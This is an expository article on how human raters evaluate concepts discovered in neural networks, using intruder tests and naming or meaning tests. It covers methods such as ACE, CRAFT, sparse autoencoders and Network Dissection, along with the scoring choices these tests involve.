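# Intruder and meaning tests: how human raters evaluate concepts discovered in neural networks

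## What are discovered concepts, and what are the two tests meant to show?

In intruder tests and meaning tests, human raters judge the concepts an algorithm has found inside a neural network. The tests are part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In an intruder test, raters pick the one example that does not belong in a small set. In a meaning test, raters name what a set of examples has in common, or judge a name proposed by someone else, and researchers measure how much the raters agree. Both tests appeared in a 2019 paper on image classifiers, and researchers have since adapted the intruder test to language models.

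In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues examined a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, including "police van". They ran an algorithm that cut 50 photographs from that class into patches and grouped the patches for which the network had similar internal values. One group consisted of pieces of tyre, another of pieces of police logo, and another of pieces of asphalt. No one had labelled the patches, and the algorithm's output contained no words. People named the groups "tyre" and "asphalt" after looking at them.

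A discovered concept is a group of inputs, or parts of inputs, that an algorithm finds in a network's activations without a human defining it first. In earlier work, a user who suspected that stripes mattered for the class "zebra" had to collect pictures of stripes and measure their effect on the network. Ghorbani and colleagues objected that people can only query the concepts they think of, and may think of the wrong ones.

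Researchers do not agree on what the word "concept" should cover. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) cites one definition in which concepts are features that humans can interpret and that matter for the model's decision. By default, the survey itself uses a looser definition, in which a concept is a notion that someone can describe in natural language, such as "ear" or "fluffy ear". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept without reference to people, as any function that assigns each input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Tests with raters make sense only under this last kind of definition, because if concepts had to be interpretable by definition, there would be nothing to test.

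### Activations and the three discovery methods

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is called an activation vector. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) describes an image classifier whose first ten layers convert a photograph into an activation vector. The later layers work from that vector, so two photographs with nearly the same vector are nearly interchangeable for the rest of the network.

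Researchers can interpret such a vector one neuron at a time, by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly (its top-activating examples) and looking for what they share. This often fails because a single neuron can activate for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons and also have a value for every input. Work on the two tests mostly uses three methods to find groups or directions worth studying.

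ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), the algorithm in the police van example, finds concepts by clustering image segments. It cuts each photograph into 15 large, 50 medium and 80 small segments to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full photograph, passes it through the network and records the activation vector in a late layer. K-means, a standard clustering procedure, then groups the vectors into 25 clusters by distance. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster. It discards clusters whose segments come from only one or a few photographs, so that a patch of grass beside one police van does not count as a concept of the class.

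Clustering puts every patch in exactly one group, even a patch that shows both a wheel and asphalt. Matrix factorisation allows a patch to contain several concepts. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) take crops from the photographs and stack their activation vectors into a matrix A, with one row per crop. They search for two smaller matrices without negative entries, U and W, whose product UWᵀ is as close as possible to A. Each column of W is a direction that serves as one concept, and each entry of U is the amount of one concept in one crop. They interpret each concept by looking at the crops with the largest entries for it. For the class "chain saw", they interpret six concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

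A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained such autoencoders on small language models, one of which has activation vectors of 512 numbers. For each vector x, the autoencoder computes a list of coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Mᵀc. Training minimises

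‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁,

that is, the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, so that only a few dictionary entries take part in rebuilding any one vector. Each entry is called a latent, as in Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, and each latent is a candidate concept. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues inspected activated mostly on apostrophes and, more weakly, on other punctuation.

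Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that all three methods approximate the matrix of activations by a product of a dictionary and a table of coefficients. They differ in which coefficients they allow. Clustering represents each input with one concept, factorisation with any non-negative mixture of concepts, and a sparse autoencoder with a mixture of a few. On the image classifier ResNet50, clustering reconstructed the activations less accurately than non-negative factorisation, with a relative error of 0.66 against 0.57, but its concepts changed less when the researchers repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images.

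### Why researchers ask people

All of these procedures minimise an error in reproducing activations, which does not measure whether people can understand the result. A dictionary can reproduce a network's activations very well even if nobody can make sense of its entries. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) warn that a sparse autoencoder's features are not guaranteed to match the concepts people find meaningful, unless the autoencoder's built-in assumptions happen to reflect the structure of the data.

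For most machine learning systems, researchers can answer such a question by comparing outputs with known answers, such as the labels in a classifier's dataset. Discovered concepts come without labels, and there is no list of a network's true concepts to compare them with. Squires and Ravikumar point to findings that the same sparse autoencoder, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, can return very different concepts, and when two runs disagree, neither can be used to check the other.

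Klotz and colleagues try to get round this by using image collections in which people have already recorded attributes, such as whether a bird has a striped belly. For each attribute, they search for the latent, or small set of latents, that is active on the images with that attribute and inactive on the rest. This is cheap because it needs no new raters, and they describe the annotations as a scalable stand-in for human judgement. However, a latent for a pattern that no annotator thought to record gets no credit, even if anyone shown its top-activating examples would recognise the pattern at once. Finding such unforeseen concepts was the motivation for automatic discovery.

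Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, list six common criteria for evaluating discovered concepts, including completeness (whether the concepts suffice to explain the network's predictions), causality and diversity. None of them involves showing people a concept to find out whether they understand it. Paulo and Belrose regard human evaluation as the gold standard for testing this.

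### Three properties and two tests

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged that a precise definition of a concept "is not easy" and instead listed three properties that concepts should have for people to understand explanations based on them.

- **Meaningfulness.** An example of the concept has a meaning on its own. A single pixel has none, while a patch with a texture or a part of an object does. Different people should also associate similar meanings with the concept.
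- **Coherency**, or coherence. The examples are perceptually similar to one another and different from examples of other concepts. All examples of "black and white striped" have black and white stripes.
- **Importance.** The network needs the concept in order to predict the class correctly.

The intruder test checks coherence. In the 2019 version, each item (one question put to a rater) had six images, five from one concept and an intruder from elsewhere. A rater can find the intruder reliably only if the five resemble one another and the sixth differs from them, which are the two parts of the definition of coherence. The meaning test checks meaningfulness, in particular whether different people attach similar meanings to the same examples. Raters may supply the names themselves, as they did in 2019, or vote on names from others. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space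 Decomposition* (2023), 30 participants did both and also took an intruder test.

Both tests are worth running because a concept can have one property without the other. Participants in a user study for *FaCT* (2025), a method for explaining image classifiers, were told in their instructions that a simple concept may be visually clear but hard to name. Such a concept should do well in an intruder test and badly in a naming task. Paulo and Belrose defend the same point on principle. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating from non-activating examples, even if that meaning doesn't fit into a short phrase.

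Neither test measures how important a concept is to the network's predictions. Raters see images or passages of text but never the predictions, so their answers do not show what the network would do without the concept. For example, the asphalt patches look alike, and most people would call them "asphalt" or "road", but Ghorbani and colleagues found that asphalt was not important for recognising a police van, whereas the lettering on the vehicle was. To measure importance, researchers intervene on the network or calculate how its output changes along the direction of the concept.

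### The reviewer's objection

One reviewer of *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) called the three properties "ill-defined, inconsistent, and overall vacuous" in a review published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared. The reviewer's main example was cars, which surely form a meaningful concept even though one car can look very different from another. The same holds for people, chairs and phones. Perceptual similarity seemed to the reviewer to be a much lower-level property than meaning. After reading both definitions, the reviewer could not tell whether "zebra pattern" was supposed to be a high-level concept or only a texture.

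The published paper still defines coherence as perceptual similarity, with the caveat that the three properties are only a starting point. The objection therefore still applies, and it affects what an intruder score can show. Suppose a concept contains a red hatchback from the side, the front of a white taxi and a dark convertible seen from above, and the intruder is a red tractor. A rater who judges by appearance may well pick the convertible, while one who judges by type of object will pick the tractor. If the test measures perceptual similarity, this concept deserves a low score, even though everyone could name it. A low score is then weak evidence that a concept means nothing to people, and a high score may reflect only a shared colour or texture.

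The wording of the 2019 experiment adds to the difficulty, because Ghorbani and colleagues defined coherence by perceptual likeness but asked raters for the image that was "conceptually" different. Raters could answer on either basis, and we cannot tell from a correct answer which they used. With ACE's output, both bases will often lead to the same answer. The algorithm groups segments by distance in activation space, a measure its designers chose because it tracks perceptual similarity, and then discards the segments furthest from each group's centre. A varied group like the cars is therefore less likely to reach the raters.

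One solution is to define coherence differently. Researchers who study topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a text collection into themes, have used intruder tests for longer. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) defines coherence as the sense that a set of words, seen together, lets a reader recognise an identifiable category. Cars are coherent by that standard. But a rater who has recognised the category only needs to find a word for it to complete a meaning test, so coherence and meaningfulness are less distinct than the 2019 list suggests. Fel, Boutin and colleagues attribute the lack of good metrics for comparing discovery methods to this unsettled notion of a concept.

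Even with an agreed definition, a failed item could have more than one cause. Ghorbani and colleagues found a few groups that looked incoherent to them, and could not tell whether the algorithm had made an error or the network represents things as similar that humans see as different. ACE also separated groups that can look similar to humans, returning wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts for one class. Five patches of wavy ocean are easy to tell from a tyre but much harder to tell from a patch of calm ocean, so the score for "wavy ocean" depends heavily on where the researcher gets the intruder.

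## How does an intruder test work?

The intruder test was first applied to words, in a study of topic models. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the themes that these models find in text mean anything to people. In a topic model, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. One topic learned from New York Times articles gave high probabilities to "play", "film", "movie" and "theater", which are clearly related. Researchers usually argued for their models by printing a few such lists. As with discovered concepts, they had no list of correct topics to score a model against.

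### Word intrusion

Chang and colleagues called their test word intrusion. To build each item, they picked a topic at random and took its five most probable words. They added an intruder, drawn at random from words with a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. They shuffled the six words, and raters picked the one that did not belong. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple", because the other five are animals. People tend to choose at random when nothing connects the words, as in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

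The intruder has to be improbable in the topic under test because it might otherwise belong with the other words. If the researchers had added "sheep" to the animals, raters would have had no way to identify it as the intruder, and a coherent topic would have received a low score. The intruder also has to be probable in another topic, because a word that is improbable in every topic is usually rare. Raters might reject a technical term because they had never seen it, without noticing that the other words were animals. "Apple" is an everyday word like "horse", so raters can't pick it out just because it is unfamiliar.

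For the same reason, the researchers told raters to focus on the meanings of the words and ignore spelling and grammar. They also removed proper nouns before fitting the models, because the task had required too much encyclopedic knowledge in early trials.

The score for a topic is its model precision, the share of raters who choose the planted word:

MP = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω).

Here S is the number of raters, iₛ is the word that rater s chose, ω is the planted intruder, and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, answered each item, so the score for one topic moves in steps of 12.5 percentage points. A job had ten items and paid between 7 and 15 US cents. A worker who guessed would be right one time in six.

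Chang and colleagues used this score to compare three topic models. They fitted each model to New York Times articles and to Wikipedia, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. Researchers usually compared such models by held-out likelihood, which meant fitting each model to 80% of the documents and calculating how probable it made the words in the remaining 20%. The correlated topic model (CTM), which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, usually did best by conventional measures. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its average log-likelihood per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most widely used topic model. But raters did worst on CTM's topics. Across all the models, those with higher likelihood tended to have lower precision.

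The researchers suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained. They also say CTM may have scored low because the intruder for one topic came from another topic closely correlated with it. That would have made the items harder even if the topics were no less coherent. Precision also tended to be lower when the displayed words had more dictionary senses, although the correlation was weak (−0.235).

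A companion task, topic intrusion, tested whether a model had assigned the right topics to a document. Raters read the title and first few sentences of an article and saw four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three were the topics with the largest shares in that document according to the model, and the fourth was an intruder chosen at random from those with low shares. The score, called topic log odds, depends on how badly a rater misses:

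TLO = (1/S) Σₛ (log θ* − log θₛ),

where θ* is the share of the document that the model assigns to the true intruder and θₛ is the share it assigns to the topic that rater s chose. If the true intruder has a share of 1% and the rater picks a topic with a share of 20%, the answer contributes log(0.01/0.20), or about −3. The highest possible score is 0, which raters reach when they never choose a topic with a larger share than the true intruder. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored close to 0. The article "Book", which ranges over history, science and commerce, was at the low end.

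### The "taxis" topic

In one LDA topic from the New York Times, the five most probable words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Eight raters saw these words and the planted intruder, and seven of them chose "taxis". At most one rater found the planted word, so the topic's precision was at most 1/8, below the 1/6 expected from guessing.

These raters were clearly not guessing, because if eight people chose at random among six words, seven or more would pick the same word only about once in 7,000 trials. They agreed that "taxis" did not belong with the political words, although the model had grouped it with them.

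A low score can therefore occur because the words have nothing in common and the raters' answers scatter, or because most of the words share an obvious theme and the raters agree on which member doesn't fit. Model precision counts both as failures, so researchers have to look at which wrong answers people gave to tell them apart. With images, too, if a discovered concept contains four tyres and a hubcap that looks nothing like them, raters may all choose the hubcap instead of the intruder, and the researcher will record a low score for a concept that is mostly about tyres.

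In an intruder test, "correct" only means that the rater's choice matches the algorithm's grouping. Chang and colleagues seem to have been aware of this, since they let raters see the "correct" answer after each response but presented it as another user's choice and encouraged raters to go by their own opinion.

*In Search of Coherence and Consensus* (Morstatter and Liu, 2018) reproduced model precision with eight raters per item and proposed an additional measure, Model Precision Choose Two, of how well a topic's top words relate to each other. Raters choose a second word after the intruder, which is informative in a case like "taxis". If the topic is coherent, raters who have found the intruder have no good reason to prefer any particular second word, so their second choices should scatter. If one of the topic's own words doesn't fit, many of them will choose it.

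### From words to image patches

Ghorbani and colleagues applied the test to image networks in 2019, citing the work on topic models. Thirty participants answered 34 items of six images each. The researchers discarded the answers to the first four items, which were for practice. The other 30 items appeared in random order. Fifteen used concepts discovered by the ACE algorithm, and 15 used concepts that people had labelled in the existing Broden image dataset.

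Participants correctly answered 99% of the items with discovered concepts, an average of 14.9 out of 15 (±0.3), and 97% of those with human-labelled concepts, an average of 14.6 out of 15 (±0.7). The 30 participants made roughly 3 mistakes in 450 answers on the discovered concepts and 12 in 450 on the labelled ones.

The human-labelled items provide a baseline for interpreting low scores. If participants had found only 70% of the intruders in ACE's concepts, the concepts might have been incoherent, but the images might also have been too small, the instructions unclear or the participants bored. Those problems would also lower scores on the labelled concepts, so a gap between the two sets points to the concepts themselves. The baseline also sets a realistic target, since an algorithm's concepts are unlikely to be much easier for people than concepts that people defined. Morstatter and Liu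 included especially easy questions only to identify workers who were not paying attention. They planned to exclude anyone who missed more than a quarter of these questions, but nobody missed that many.

In the 2019 experiment, both scores were close to the maximum, so there was no meaningful gap to interpret. The difference of about nine answers does not show that ACE's concepts are more coherent than human ones. It could have arisen because ACE discards untypical segments, whereas images that share a human label may vary a good deal in appearance.

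Scores this high also don't distinguish a barely coherent concept from one whose examples are almost identical, since participants would find the intruder in both cases. The items may have been easy because the five concept images were so alike or because the intruder was so different. For example, a patch of sky is easy to spot among five patches of tyre, but also among five assorted car parts. To separate these possibilities, the researchers would have needed harder intruders, which participants would have missed for some concepts.

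The number of concepts tested also matters. Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 classes with 25 clusters each, for up to 2,500 candidate concepts before the algorithm discarded any, and they tested 15. If 5% of the concepts were incoherent, a random sample of 15 would include none of those almost half the time. The result is good evidence that most of ACE's concepts are coherent enough to pass an easy test, and it is compatible with the researchers' remark that a few are not.

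### Number of options

Later researchers have varied almost every part of the procedure, so accuracies from different studies are rarely comparable. The simplest difference is the number of options. In *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (2021), two annotators saw three tweets, two from one topic and one from another. Raters in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) chose among four passages. Paulo and Belrose used five passages, and *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), a study of topic models, used four top words and one intruder. Chance accuracy is 33% with three options, 25% with four, 20% with five and 17% with six. An accuracy of 50% is therefore much less impressive in the tweet study than in the 2009 study.

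The number of options also affects how much raters can learn about the concept. Suppose a concept consists of animals and the item shows an eagle, a mole and an aeroplane. A rater may decide that the eagle and the aeroplane belong together because both fly, and pick the mole as the intruder. If the item also showed a cow, a pig and a dog, hardly anyone would make that mistake. But each extra member could be a misfit like "taxis", and it gives raters more to compare.

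### Source of the intruder

An intruder taken at random from a large collection is usually the easiest to find, because it differs from the other examples in many ways. For example, the CRAFT algorithm found a jeans concept in photographs of chain saws. Raters can spot a piece of a goldfish photograph among these crops by its colour or setting, without noticing that the other crops show jeans. If the intruder is a tree trunk from another chain saw photograph, the setting no longer helps, and raters have to see what the other crops have in common. Fel and colleagues likewise took their intruders for CRAFT from a different concept of the same class, and even experts in machine learning found only 70% of them.

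An easy intruder also makes a correct answer less informative. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduces an image classifier that learns its own concepts during training. In one of the paper's sample items, the intruder is the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Raters who noticed either difference would have answered correctly, so a correct answer doesn't show whether they understood the concept as a kind of animal or as a range of colours.

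For text, researchers often draw the intruder from material that belongs to another concept. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency* (2012) took it from the twenty top-scoring words of a different topic. Paulo and Belrose used passages that activate other latents of the sparse autoencoder but not the latent under test. Their reasoning closely follows that of the 2009 work. A passage that does not activate the tested latent should not be another example of its concept, and because the passage activates other latents, it contains something the autoencoder represents.

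If the intruder comes from a concept that is too similar, as with wavy and calm ocean, a low score may mean only that the two concepts are hard to tell apart, and accuracy alone can't distinguish this from a concept whose own examples don't fit together. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* tests distinctness in a separate task, in which raters work with a mixture of words from two topics. The researchers choose pairs of topics that are especially easy to confuse.

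### Strength of the examples

Researchers must also choose which members of the concept to show. Chang and colleagues always used the five most probable words, which represent a topic at its clearest. The 2021 re-run in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* sampled five of the top ten, so that less typical words could also appear. Average accuracy was between 70% and 80%, similar to the roughly 80% that Chang and colleagues found for LDA in 2009.

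In a neural network, the corresponding choice is how strongly the examples activate the concept. Many researchers show only the top-activating examples. Paulo and Belrose instead sorted each latent's activating passages into ten deciles by strength, picked a decile at random for each item, and took all four concept passages from it. They rated the items themselves, without seeing which decile had been picked. Over 56 latents, they found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the highest deciles. Testing only the strongest activations would have produced the higher figure, even though most passages that activate a latent do so less strongly.

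The two researchers also tried a version in which all five passages activate the same latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile. If a latent stood for something simply present or absent, strong and weak examples would look alike, and accuracy would stay near the chance level of 20%. They gave this version to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead of people. When the intruder came from the weakest decile and the other passages from the strongest, the model found it 51% of the time, so for at least some latents the weak examples differ noticeably from the strong ones. When most of the passages were weak, its accuracy was essentially never above chance.

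### Highlighting

Raters can take in a word or an image patch at a glance, but a passage of text contains many things that might matter. Paulo and Belrose used passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and marked the tokens on which the latent was active, which makes the task much easier. If a latent activates on apostrophes, for example, four passages about unrelated subjects will seem to have nothing in common unless the apostrophes are marked.

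An intruder does not activate the latent, so it would have no highlighted tokens, and raters could identify it without reading the text. To prevent this, the researchers highlighted random tokens in the intruder, matching their number to the average in the other passages, rounded down. An attentive rater might still recognise the intruder by the layout of its highlights, because many latents activate on several neighbouring tokens, whereas randomly chosen tokens are usually scattered across the passage. For those latents, highlighting a run of neighbouring tokens in the intruder would be a fairer match.

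### A "none" option

In most intruder tests, raters have to choose an intruder even if they see no pattern. The 2025 study with the black-coated bird added a "None" option for raters who could not decide. Every item contained exactly one intruder, so the researchers counted "None" as incorrect.

Letting raters answer "None" lowers scores because it removes some lucky guesses. Suppose raters recognise the intruder in 70% of five-option items and have no idea in the rest. If they must choose, guessing raises their score to 76%. If they answer "None" whenever they are unsure, it stays at 70%. In practice some people guess anyway, so two groups that recognise the same intruders can get different scores if one is more willing to guess.

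*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* handles uncertainty differently. Raters had to choose a word, but they also reported whether they were familiar with most of the words and, if not, whether they could still answer confidently. Raters said they knew the words over 90% of the time for two of the three topic models. The figure was 70% for the third, a neural model that tended to produce specialised topics, and raters' accuracy on its topics rose substantially when the researchers excluded answers from people who did not know the words. A plain "none" option would not have distinguished these people from those who knew every word but saw no connection.

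Raters can miss a theme even when all the words are familiar. One topic from the New York Times included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks", and 23% of raters found the intruder, not much more than the 17% expected from guessing. The words are connected by the newspaper's property listings, and raters who did not have such listings in mind had little reason to group "taxes" with "bedroom".

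## How does a meaning test work?

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 participants a meaning test on concepts that ACE had found. The questionnaire had 19 questions, and the researchers discarded the first four, which were for practice.

### The 2019 naming experiment

In each question, participants saw two sets of four image segments, along with the photographs the segments came from. One set belonged to a single concept, and the other contained random segments from photographs of the same class. Participants chose the more meaningful set and then described it in one word.

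Participants chose the concept's segments 95.6% of the time, an average of 14.3 out of 15 (±1.0), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This part of the test probably measures coherence more than meaning. Four pieces of tyre look more alike than a piece of tyre, a headlight, some sky and a kerb, and a participant can see that without knowing what a tyre is.

The one-word descriptions test meaning more directly. For each question, the researchers counted how many participants used the same word or a synonym. In their example, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The modal-name share, which is the fraction of raters who give the most frequent name when synonyms count as one name, was therefore 63%.

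Agreement on this example was above average. Across all 15 questions, an average of 56% of participants gave the most common name (56% in the paper's text, 55% in a figure caption), and 77% gave one of the two most common names. For a typical concept, about 17 of the 30 participants gave the most common name, six gave the second most common and seven wrote something else.

These figures depend heavily on which words count as synonyms. Someone who writes "face" and someone who writes "person" may well have noticed the same thing in the images. If the researchers had merged those two names, the share in the example would have been 90% instead of 63%. They mention another set of answers, "bike, wheel, motorbike", that is even harder to sort, because "bike" can be short for "motorbike" and both have wheels. They do not explain how they decided which words were synonyms.

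A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues asked how similar the participants' descriptions were. The reviewer was not sure what the 77% meant across the whole experiment and suggested a similarity score, which could give "face" partial credit for being close to "person" and give "asphalt" almost none. The published paper has neither a similarity score nor an agreement coefficient, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

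Unlike the intruder test, the naming task had no human-labelled concepts as a baseline. Participants named only the set they had chosen, which was nearly always ACE's. If the researchers had asked participants to name the random segments of police vans, many might have agreed on "car" or "van", especially with the original photographs in view. We therefore can't tell how much of the 56% was due to the concepts.

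### Four versions of the test

Researchers have tested meaning in four ways, and the results answer different questions:

- **Free naming.** Raters write their own names. The answers show whether people arrive at the same name independently.
- **Accepting or rejecting another rater's name.** The answers show whether a name seems reasonable to people who did not think of it.
- **Judging a name chosen by a machine.** The answers depend on the naming program as well as on the concept.
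- **Sorting new examples with a written description.** Raters see the description but not the examples behind it. Their accuracy shows whether the description contains enough information to recognise the concept.

### Free naming

Before the 2019 experiment, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used free naming on single neurons in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They had trained an early image network to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. The training data did not label the objects in the photographs, and the researchers wanted to know whether some neurons had come to detect objects anyway. They let raters use any words they liked, because a fixed list might have left out an unexpected property.

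Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 60 image segments that activated a unit most strongly. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ordered from simple to complex: simple elements and colours, textures, surfaces, object parts, objects, and whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit. Workers could submit their answers only after marking all three as misfits.

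A unit's score was its precision, the percentage of images that fitted the name the worker gave the unit. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Among these, workers mostly named units in early layers after colours and simple elements, and more often named units in later layers after objects and scenes. Workers found more object detectors in the scene network than in a network of the same design trained on object labels.

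Precision measures how well a worker's name for a unit fits the images, while the modal-name share measures how well it matches the names other people gave. Workers can disagree on a name and still both have high precision, since "lamp" and "bright spot" could each fit 90% of the images. Broad names also tend to have higher precision. If 40 of the 60 images show dogs and 20 show cats, "dog" has a precision of 67% and falls below the threshold, while "animal" reaches 100%.

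When several raters describe the same unit, researchers often need to reduce their answers to one name. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), which reuses the names from the scene network, explains how researchers did this with three raters per unit. They used the most common description if the raters agreed, and the most confident rater's description otherwise. Every unit therefore got a name, even if its three raters had seen three different things.

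### Accepting another rater's name

In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, participants named each concept after seeing segments from three images, then agreed or disagreed with names from other participants. Agreement was above 91% on every question. Accepting another person's name is easier than producing the same one, so the increase from 56% in 2019 does not show that the concepts were clearer.

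Suppose five names fit a concept equally well and each rater picks one at random. Two raters will then write the same name only one time in five, even though each would accept the other's choice.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) reports both measures for the same units, which came from a network that generated pictures of living rooms. Between five and nine workers described each of 512 units in one or two words, and for 201 units at least half of the workers used the same word. A program that compares units with labelled image regions had a confident label for 154 of these 201. Its label matched the workers' word for 104 of the 154, or 68%. Most of the other labels were only slightly more or less specific, such as "ottoman" where people had written "sofa". When raters judged the program's labels, a majority accepted 149 of the 154.

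A suggested name can also influence what raters see. Someone who has read "horizontal lines" will look for lines and find them in a staircase, a window blind and a pedestrian crossing, even if they would never have thought of lines themselves. Very broad names are hard to reject, since "object" fits almost any set of objects. A high acceptance rate shows that a name is defensible, but without a suggestion people might have chosen many different names. Researchers can estimate how lenient their raters are by including some names that belong to other concepts.

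### Judging a machine's name

Programs can name thousands of units much more cheaply than people can, and researchers then use raters to check a sample. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took their names from the Broden dataset, in which people have labelled individual image regions with 1,197 objects, parts, materials, colours and other categories. For each unit, their program marks the region M where the unit is most active and compares it with the region L that has a given label:

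IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

A label's score is the area that the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over all relevant images. A unit receives the label with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

To check the labels, raters saw 15 images with highlighted patches and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from the program and others from the people who had named the scene network's units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that the raters did not know which were which. They accepted 76% to 91% of the human names, depending on the layer. They accepted 37% of the program's names in the first layer, rising to 71% in the last, so they were not approving every phrase.

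Bau and colleagues included only the 882 of 1,376 units whose human names an earlier group of raters had approved. A second group still rejected between 9% and 24% of those names in the comparison. These acceptance rates don't apply to the whole network, because the researchers had removed the units that people found hardest to name.

A rater may reject a program's name for a unit because the examples have no common theme, or because the program failed to identify the theme they share. For texture units in the last layer, raters accepted 96% of the human names and 39% of the program's. The second cause was evidently the problem here, since people had found acceptable names. Without human names for comparison, the two causes are harder to separate. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), three raters per neuron used a five-point scale to judge how well a machine-generated description matched the ten top-activating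 images, so a low rating could have had either cause.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, separated the causes by asking two questions. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into vectors and gives similar vectors to an image and a fitting caption. Each latent has its own dictionary vector p, which the researchers compared with CLIP's vectors t(v) for the 20,000 most frequent English words v. The name of the latent is the word with the most similar vector:

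name = argmaxᵥ cos(p, t(v)).

Since the program chooses this word without looking at the latent's top-activating images, those images provide a useful check on the name.

The researchers circulated their survey internally, and 22 people responded. Each saw 24 concepts, of which 15 were latents from the autoencoder and nine were CLIP's own neurons, named by CLIP-Dissect. For each concept, respondents saw a word and 12 top-activating images, four from each of three datasets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a concept that people can understand, and then whether the word described it accurately. If they found no common concept, they could answer "Not Applicable" to the second question. One practice example paired the word "specified" with images that had no recognisable theme.

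Respondents generally rated the latents higher than the neurons for both consistency and naming. Rao and colleagues had deliberately sampled latents whose closest word was a good, middling or poor match for the dictionary vector, and respondents found the poorly matched latents less consistent. Respondents also considered some concepts consistent but badly named, which a single question about the name would not have revealed. Because the study used only 24 concepts and an internal group of respondents, it supports the comparison with CLIP's neurons better than it supports any estimate of how many latents have good names.

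### Sorting new examples with a description

In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (2020), Laina, Fong and Vedaldi considered free naming too subjective, even when researchers average several people's answers. They also pointed out that it gives no way to check whether a name is accurate. They therefore gave raters a task with right and wrong answers.

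The researchers studied image groups from two networks, SeLa and MoCo, which had learned from photographs without labels. Each network yielded 3,000 groups. In the first version of the test, raters saw ten images from a group, then chose which of two new images also belonged to it. The researchers called the raters' accuracy learnability. In the second version, a short written description replaced the ten images, and the researchers called accuracy describability. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both versions.

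Each group had 20 items, and three people answered each item. In the second version, raters could answer only one item per group per day, because otherwise they might have learned the group from the test images instead of relying on the description.

Human-written descriptions worked very well for most groups. Laina and colleagues sorted the groups by purity, a measure of how far the images in a group share one label in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Average describability was between 94% and 99% in every purity range except the lowest. Some groups were easy to describe but only moderately pure, because ImageNet had no label for what they showed. One such group consisted of babies, and its most frequent label was "bassinet", a type of cradle.

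Results for the least pure groups were mixed. With SeLa's groups, raters were right 84% of the time when they had a description and 72% when they had ten examples. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase such as "low quality photo" can be more helpful than a few examples. Raters who see ten blurry photographs may look for a common object and never consider the blur. With MoCo's groups, raters did better with examples (90%) than with a description (78%).

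Using both versions also helps explain a low score. If raters do badly with a description but well with examples, the group is coherent and the description is inadequate, perhaps because the concept is hard to put into words. If they do badly with both, the group probably isn't coherent.

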